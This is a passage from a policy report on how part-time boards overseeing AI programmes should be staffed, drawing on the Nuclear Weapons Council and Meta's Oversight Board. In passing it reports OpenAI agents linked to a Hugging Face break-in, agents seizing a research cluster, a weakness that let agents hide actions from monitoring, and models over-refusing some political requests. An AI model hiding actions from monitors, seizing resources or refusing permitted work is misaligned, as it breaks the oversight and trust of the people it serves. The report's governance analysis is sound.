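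Delegating authority to one full-time official avoids most of these problems. The official can follow the work every day, learn which alerts matter and decide within the hour. However, the official will soon know much more than the board members and may become the real decision-maker. If the official also reports to the programme's managers, the board has handed its power back to the people it supervises. As a safeguard, the board can let the official stop work indefinitely but approve risky work only until the next meeting, when the approval lapses unless members renew it. This works better for training than for a product launch, because thousands of customers may already depend on a launched model by the time the board meets.

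Emergency meetings keep decisions with the board's members. If the imagined board had called one for every decision in the timeline, it would have met eleven times in twelve weeks, which is too often for a part-time board. Meeting only for the Hugging Face break-in, the first warning about Astra, its release and the September incident would have added four meetings to the quarter. Most boards could probably manage that, but their members would have to act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July but did not publish its technical report until 26 August, more than five weeks later. At a meeting on 21 July, members would have had to rely heavily on what managers believed at the time.

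A board can also review a decision afterwards, when members have more facts and no deadline. This cannot undo a break-in or a harmful release, but it can improve the rules for the next case if the reviewers can examine whatever they need to. Fortune reports that when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, to investigate the July incident, it limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the messages in May and the final days before 19 July, when agents took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

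In October the same two organisations published the results of a pilot review from earlier in 2026. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. A part-time board could require that verification, choose the period the reviewers examine, and refuse to approve another release until it has their report.

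## What staff and secretariat does such a board need?

A part-time board can act between meetings only if someone watches the programme on its behalf. The secretariat usually does this, along with five other jobs that members with full-time work elsewhere have little time to do themselves.

Most of the evidence on how to staff such a board comes from two existing boards. The Nuclear Weapons Council consists of senior officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, and borrows its staff from both. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for an Oversight Board of outside experts, who have their own staff and rule on which posts the company should remove. Neither board supervises the training of AI models, though the Oversight Board increasingly deals with automated moderation and AI-generated posts.

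### What the secretariat does

Someone has to choose what reaches the members. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or roughly one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Part-time members could not read every appeal, so whoever selects the cases has great influence over what the Board considers.

In an AI programme, a definition may determine which systems a board reviews without many people noticing. Congress told a separate Pentagon team to assess the department's major AI systems, but the law covers only those with at least 500 users a year and excludes any still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A good secretariat would check which systems such a definition excludes and put one or two of them on the agenda.

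Sending every issue up to the board does not work either. In GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Council* (2015), some officials complained that issues had gone to the Council before its support committees had fully examined them. They thought this gave members worse information and caused delays.

The secretariat also has to test the programme managers' claims, or find someone who can. The Nuclear Weapons Council asked the Pentagon's program evaluation office to assess parts of the Energy Department's work on warheads and factories. This meant one member's department was checking another's, which is better than relying on a department's account of its own work. The Oversight Board has its own data team, so it could measure the effect itself after Meta relaxed its rules on the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr"). The team used a database of posts and found that widely viewed posts containing the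 word had risen by 19.5%.

Board papers need to show members the options and any disagreement among the staff. For a model release, a paper might compare a full launch, a launch to vetted customers and a month of further testing, and name any tester who objected to the recommended choice. If the paper contains only a recommendation, members can do little except accept it or send it back. The law on the Nuclear Weapons Council, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 U.S.C. § 179*, requires the chairman to send out the agenda and documents at least seven days before a meeting, but only "to the extent possible". A member who disagrees with the Council's assessment of the nuclear budget must explain why in writing, and the explanation goes to Congress.

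Someone must also record the reasons for each decision, or new members will not know why their predecessors accepted a risk. Twice a year, the Council must tell Congress's defence committees when it met, what it decided and why, and what the other options were. Since 2022 it has also had to report which members attended. It may brief the committees instead of reporting in writing, which may leave little for later readers to consult. Congress did not ask the Pentagon's AI steering committee for any of this information.

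Tracking whether managers carry out decisions can take years. Reviews of America's nuclear forces in 2014 produced 247 detailed recommendations. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018), the Pentagon had closed another 74 in about a year and improved its tracking, but 96 were still open. Even in a field as dangerous as nuclear weapon safety, the DoD Inspector General (2016) had to recommend that officials keep basic records of what they did about a standing expert panel's advice.

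The secretariat's remaining task is to watch for triggers between meetings. One OpenAI team saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face attack. A secretariat that received security alerts directly might have told board members about those signs, provided someone was at work to read the alerts. The Sun Journal (2024) reported that the Oversight Board blamed some missed deadlines on staff leave over the December holidays. A late ruling on a Facebook post seldom does serious harm, but an AI board would need staff on duty over holidays.

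### Borrowed staff at the Nuclear Weapons Council

Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986 to coordinate the Pentagon, which sets requirements for nuclear weapons and operates them, with the part of the Energy Department that designs and maintains the warheads. The Department of Defense says an earlier Pentagon committee had lost so much staff and standing that it could no longer analyse costs properly or set priorities. Two of the Council's six current members, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for research and engineering, also sit on the AI steering committee.

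The Council and the AI committee must both by law meet at least once every three months. GAO found in 2015 that the Council in practice met about once a month, and that two support committees prepared its work. A working-level group met about twice a month to analyse issues in detail. A committee of senior executives then reviewed the analysis and turned it into a package for the Council to decide on. Either the executives or the Council could send an issue back for more work. An AI board with equally busy members could copy this arrangement, which gives staff a deadline every few weeks and senior officials a regular chance to settle issues that their staff cannot.

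By law, the two departments that the Nuclear Weapons Council oversees, Defense and Energy, provide its staff, and a Pentagon assistant secretary serves as staff director. An archived Department of Defense page, *Nuclear Weapons Council*, places the staff inside one of the Pentagon's nuclear offices. According to U.S. Strategic Command, the Energy Department's nuclear agency has also lent the Pentagon an employee to serve as executive secretary of the senior support committee. This gives the Energy Department someone working inside the Pentagon every day, and probably makes it more willing to trust the Council's papers.

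Members of the Council controlled who attended its support committees, which caused problems. Budget and evaluation officials from the Pentagon usually came, but those from the nuclear agency usually did not, because the agency's own representatives decided whether to invite them. The agency's cost experts therefore missed many discussions at a time when the estimated cost of one warhead programme had more than doubled in about five years. Officials replied that most meetings were not about money and that they consulted the experts when needed. But questions about cost can come up unexpectedly, and some officials thought that most issues were ultimately about cost. The two departments broadly accepted GAO's recommendation that these experts attend every meeting.

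The Council also had few written procedures. Its main agreement dated from 1997 and did not describe the support committees. How often the working group met depended on who was executive secretary. Some officials liked the flexibility, and the Pentagon did not want to renegotiate an agreement between two departments whenever a procedure changed. It proposed instead that the Council's chairman set out the support committees' roles in a letter, and GAO thought this proposal reasonable. An AI board could similarly set out its powers in a short charter and its working methods in a letter that the chair can revise quickly.

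It is hard to say how much the staff improved the Council's decisions. GAO judged that the Council followed most good practices for cooperation between agencies, but a congressional panel had reported in 2014 that it struggled to set priorities and find resources for them. The Council could not order either department to change its budget, so better staff papers would have solved only part of the problem.

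### Employees, detailees or independent staff?

The three sources of staff have different strengths, and no source is best at everything.

| Source | Technical knowledge | Access | Loyalty | Cost to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme's own employees | Best and most current | Already have accounts, passes and contacts | Programme managers control their pay and promotion | Almost none |
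| Detailees | Good if they come from a technical office, but may go out of date | Good in their home office, weaker elsewhere | Divided, because they will go back | Low if the home office keeps paying them |
| Independent staff | Depends on whom a small office can recruit | Only what the charter or managers allow | To the board | Highest |

A board has strong reasons to borrow staff. An engineer who helped to build a company's monitoring system knows which alerts are usually false and which logs are incomplete, while an outsider might need months to find out. AI experts are also scarce, and a small oversight office can offer them few colleagues, little computing power and little chance of promotion. Their knowledge may be out of date within a year or two of leaving a laboratory. A borrowed engineer with divided loyalties is better than an independent office whose posts stay empty, as most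 did at the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division.

A detailee who writes a damaging paper about a programme may have to work for its manager a year later. The programme's own employees are in a harder position because they still work for that manager. Nobody seems to have measured how often borrowed staff soften their findings, and many may report honestly. But even an honest engineer who spent two years on a safeguard may be slow to see that it doesn't work.

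Some simple rules would reduce these problems. A board can borrow people from an office other than the one it is examining, forbid them to review their own past work, and have its chair write their performance reviews. It can also ask each detailee's home office to guarantee in writing that the detailee will return to an equally good post. A frontier developer has fewer offices to borrow from than the Pentagon, so its safety committee might have to borrow staff from universities or outside testing organisations.

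A mix of independent staff and detailees is probably best for most AI boards. The executive secretary and at least two analysts should work only for the board, so that it keeps some independent knowledge when one person leaves. Detailees can supply expertise in particular systems. One of the independent analysts should sign each board paper and be free to attach a note if a detailee and the programme's managers agree too easily.

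### What independent staff have done for Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a good test of independent staff because its members, like those of many AI boards, have other jobs. It had 20 part-time members in early 2021, according to Merion West. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already put in. In its account of its own history, *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Board stresses that Meta could not dismiss members for decisions it disliked. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. It can reject broader recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

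With this support, the part-time members do a fair amount of work. In 2024 they issued 32 full, 31 summary and two urgent decisions, and made 48 recommendations. One earlier recommendation led Meta to start labelling AI-generated posts in May 2024. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The Board also published research in July 2026 on how AI models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI handle criticism of governments. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the models refused requests about repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones.

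The staff are most clearly useful for checking what Meta does after the Board makes a recommendation. The Board reports that Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already does 74% of the 317 recommendations made up to August 2025. But from published information, the Board could confirm only that Meta had fully carried out 60 and partly carried out another 47, about a third of the total. The rest of the 74% may include plenty of real work, but outsiders have to rely on Meta's account of it.

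One recommendation shows how the two measures can give different results. Researchers had used CrowdTangle to study posts, and the Board wanted its replacement, the Meta Content Library, to be at least as good. The Board would count the recommendation as carried out when a survey found that at least 75% of researchers could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta described improvements and conversations with users but mentioned no such survey. It called the recommendation partly implemented, marked its own work "Complete" and promised no further updates. Without staff to compare that entry with the original test, busy members might have accepted "Complete".

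Staff have not solved all of the Oversight Board's problems. In the Board's early years, Facebook answered 130 of its 156 questions about particular cases, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14, according to TheWrap's *Is Facebook's 2-Year-Old Oversight Board Really Holding the Tech Giant Accountable?*. Some critics also find the Board slow and think too few of its decisions matter. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits it with real independence from Meta and worthwhile reforms, though her title describes its promise of legitimacy as empty.

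The Board's main weakness is its funding. Meta committed $130 million when the Board started and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* (2026). The Board's annual report describes the next commitment as a single contribution of $30 million to fund the Board through 2027, whereas CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports a promise of at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028.

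In the spring, before that money arrived, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. The Board's annual report gives no headcount, so how many people remain is unclear. The trust seems to have protected members from dismissal over a single decision, but it could not stop Meta from shrinking their staff once the original money ran down.

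### A board also depends on testers

Even independent analysts mostly rely on tests that other people run. If those testers lose their jobs, a board may learn very little, even with an excellent secretariat.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work as intended before troops use them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth told it to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that month, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the number before the cut at 126, so the reduction may have been larger.

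The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But the workload of the remaining staff still rose, from about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts to almost four afterwards, leaving out military staff and contractors. Staff told GAO that they had taken on extra programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because the data was managed by a contractor whose work had stopped.

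The gap is widest in the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and new weapons, known as the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff feared that the armed services might use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

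Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, and he has argued that the Pentagon should accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops face less risk in using them. GAO reported no case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the smaller office had missed. However, such a fault could take years to appear, and fewer independent testers are now looking for one.

An AI board could have the same trouble if a developer cut its safety team or a government shrank its testing institute. Members might not notice, because their papers would still arrive on time. The secretariat should give them a list of the systems and dangers that nobody outside the programme has tested, with the number of testers at work and how that has changed since the last meeting. Members can read the list in two minutes, and it makes them less likely to assume there are no problems when nobody has tested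 for them.

### How many people would it take?

A rough calculation can show about how many staff a frontier developer's safety committee might need. All the figures in it are assumptions.

| Work in one year | Number | Analyst-days for each | Total analyst-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Reviews of training runs | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Incidents | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | | | 860 |

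The 40 days for a release might include ten to read the safety report and the raw results behind it, fifteen to repeat some of the tests, five to interview the people who ran them, five to write the board paper and five to follow up. If an analyst has 200 working days a year after holidays, training and illness, 860 days of work require 4.3 analysts.

If the number of releases doubled to 24, the total would rise to 1,340 days, or 6.7 analysts. A committee that kept 4.3 analysts would have to cut the time spent on each release from 40 days to 20, assuming the other work stayed the same. Its members might not notice, since a paper based on 20 days' work can be as long and as well written as one based on 40.

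Releases and incidents also tend to arrive together, so an annual average understates how many staff the committee needs at its busiest. One release review would occupy four analysts for two weeks. If a second model were due in the same two weeks, the committee would need eight analysts, and more if there were also an incident. Borrowed staff are particularly useful at these times, because a small permanent team can bring them in for a month.

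The estimate leaves out the work of tracking old recommendations. Meta's update for the second half of 2025 has 89 entries, 21 of which Meta marked as complete. Checking that many entries twice a year, at half a day each, would take 89 days, or nearly half an analyst's working year.

It also leaves out a constant watch for triggers. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or between five and six people each working 200 eight-hour days. That is more than all the analysis in the table. It would make more sense for the company's own full-time staff to watch the systems and send serious alerts to the board's secretariat and to managers at the same time, with one of the board's analysts on call.

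The committee would also need an executive secretary, a lawyer, someone to keep records and someone to look after secure documents and computers. With five analysts, that makes nine people. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $2.7 million. Paying the five analysts $1 million each to compete with AI companies' salaries would raise the total to $6.2 million, still less than half of what Meta added to the Oversight Board's trust in May 2026. A large developer could afford either amount, so recruiting the right people would probably be harder than paying them.

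A government board would have a different mix of work. The Pentagon's AI steering committee, for example, must write a report but does not approve releases. Even three full-time analysts, whether independent or on loan, would give it about 600 days of work a year, while its members will spend only a few hours together.

### Charter terms that make staff useful

The charter should give the board its own budget line, so that the managers it oversees cannot cut its staff for asking inconvenient questions. The Oversight Board's early experience suggests that several years' funding in advance protects a board better than a yearly grant. But a budget line alone is not enough. The defense secretary cut posts at the Pentagon's testing office after the office had received money to oversee more fast-track programmes. The charter should also set a minimum number of staff and require managers to give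 the board and whoever appoints it notice of any cut.

Staff also need a right to see documents and systems. A right to ask questions is weaker, because managers can answer late, partly or not at all, as Facebook sometimes did. Analysts at an AI company should be able to read test logs, incident reports and internal objections from their own computers, without asking the team they are checking. The charter should extend this right to data held by outside contractors, or the board may lose access when a contract ends. The company has good reasons to limit who can see a model's most dangerous capabilities, but it can address that concern by vetting the analysts.

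The executive secretary should have direct access to every member and be able to send them papers without a manager's approval. The members, or at least the chair, should hire the secretary and set their pay. Rank also matters, especially in government. Deputy directors at the Pentagon's testing office used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the armed services. A reorganisation gave those roles to more junior staff, who may find it harder to get a general to return a call.

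Finally, the charter should name, by job title, the official who must answer the board's recommendations. This official should be able to spend money and give orders, as a chief executive or a deputy secretary can. Meta's 60-day deadline would often be too long for AI. Sixty days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it had already released GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks might be reasonable for most recommendations, and two days for one that concerns an imminent release. Each recommendation should include a test of whether it has been carried out, as the Oversight Board's often do, and the board's own staff should decide whether the test has been met.
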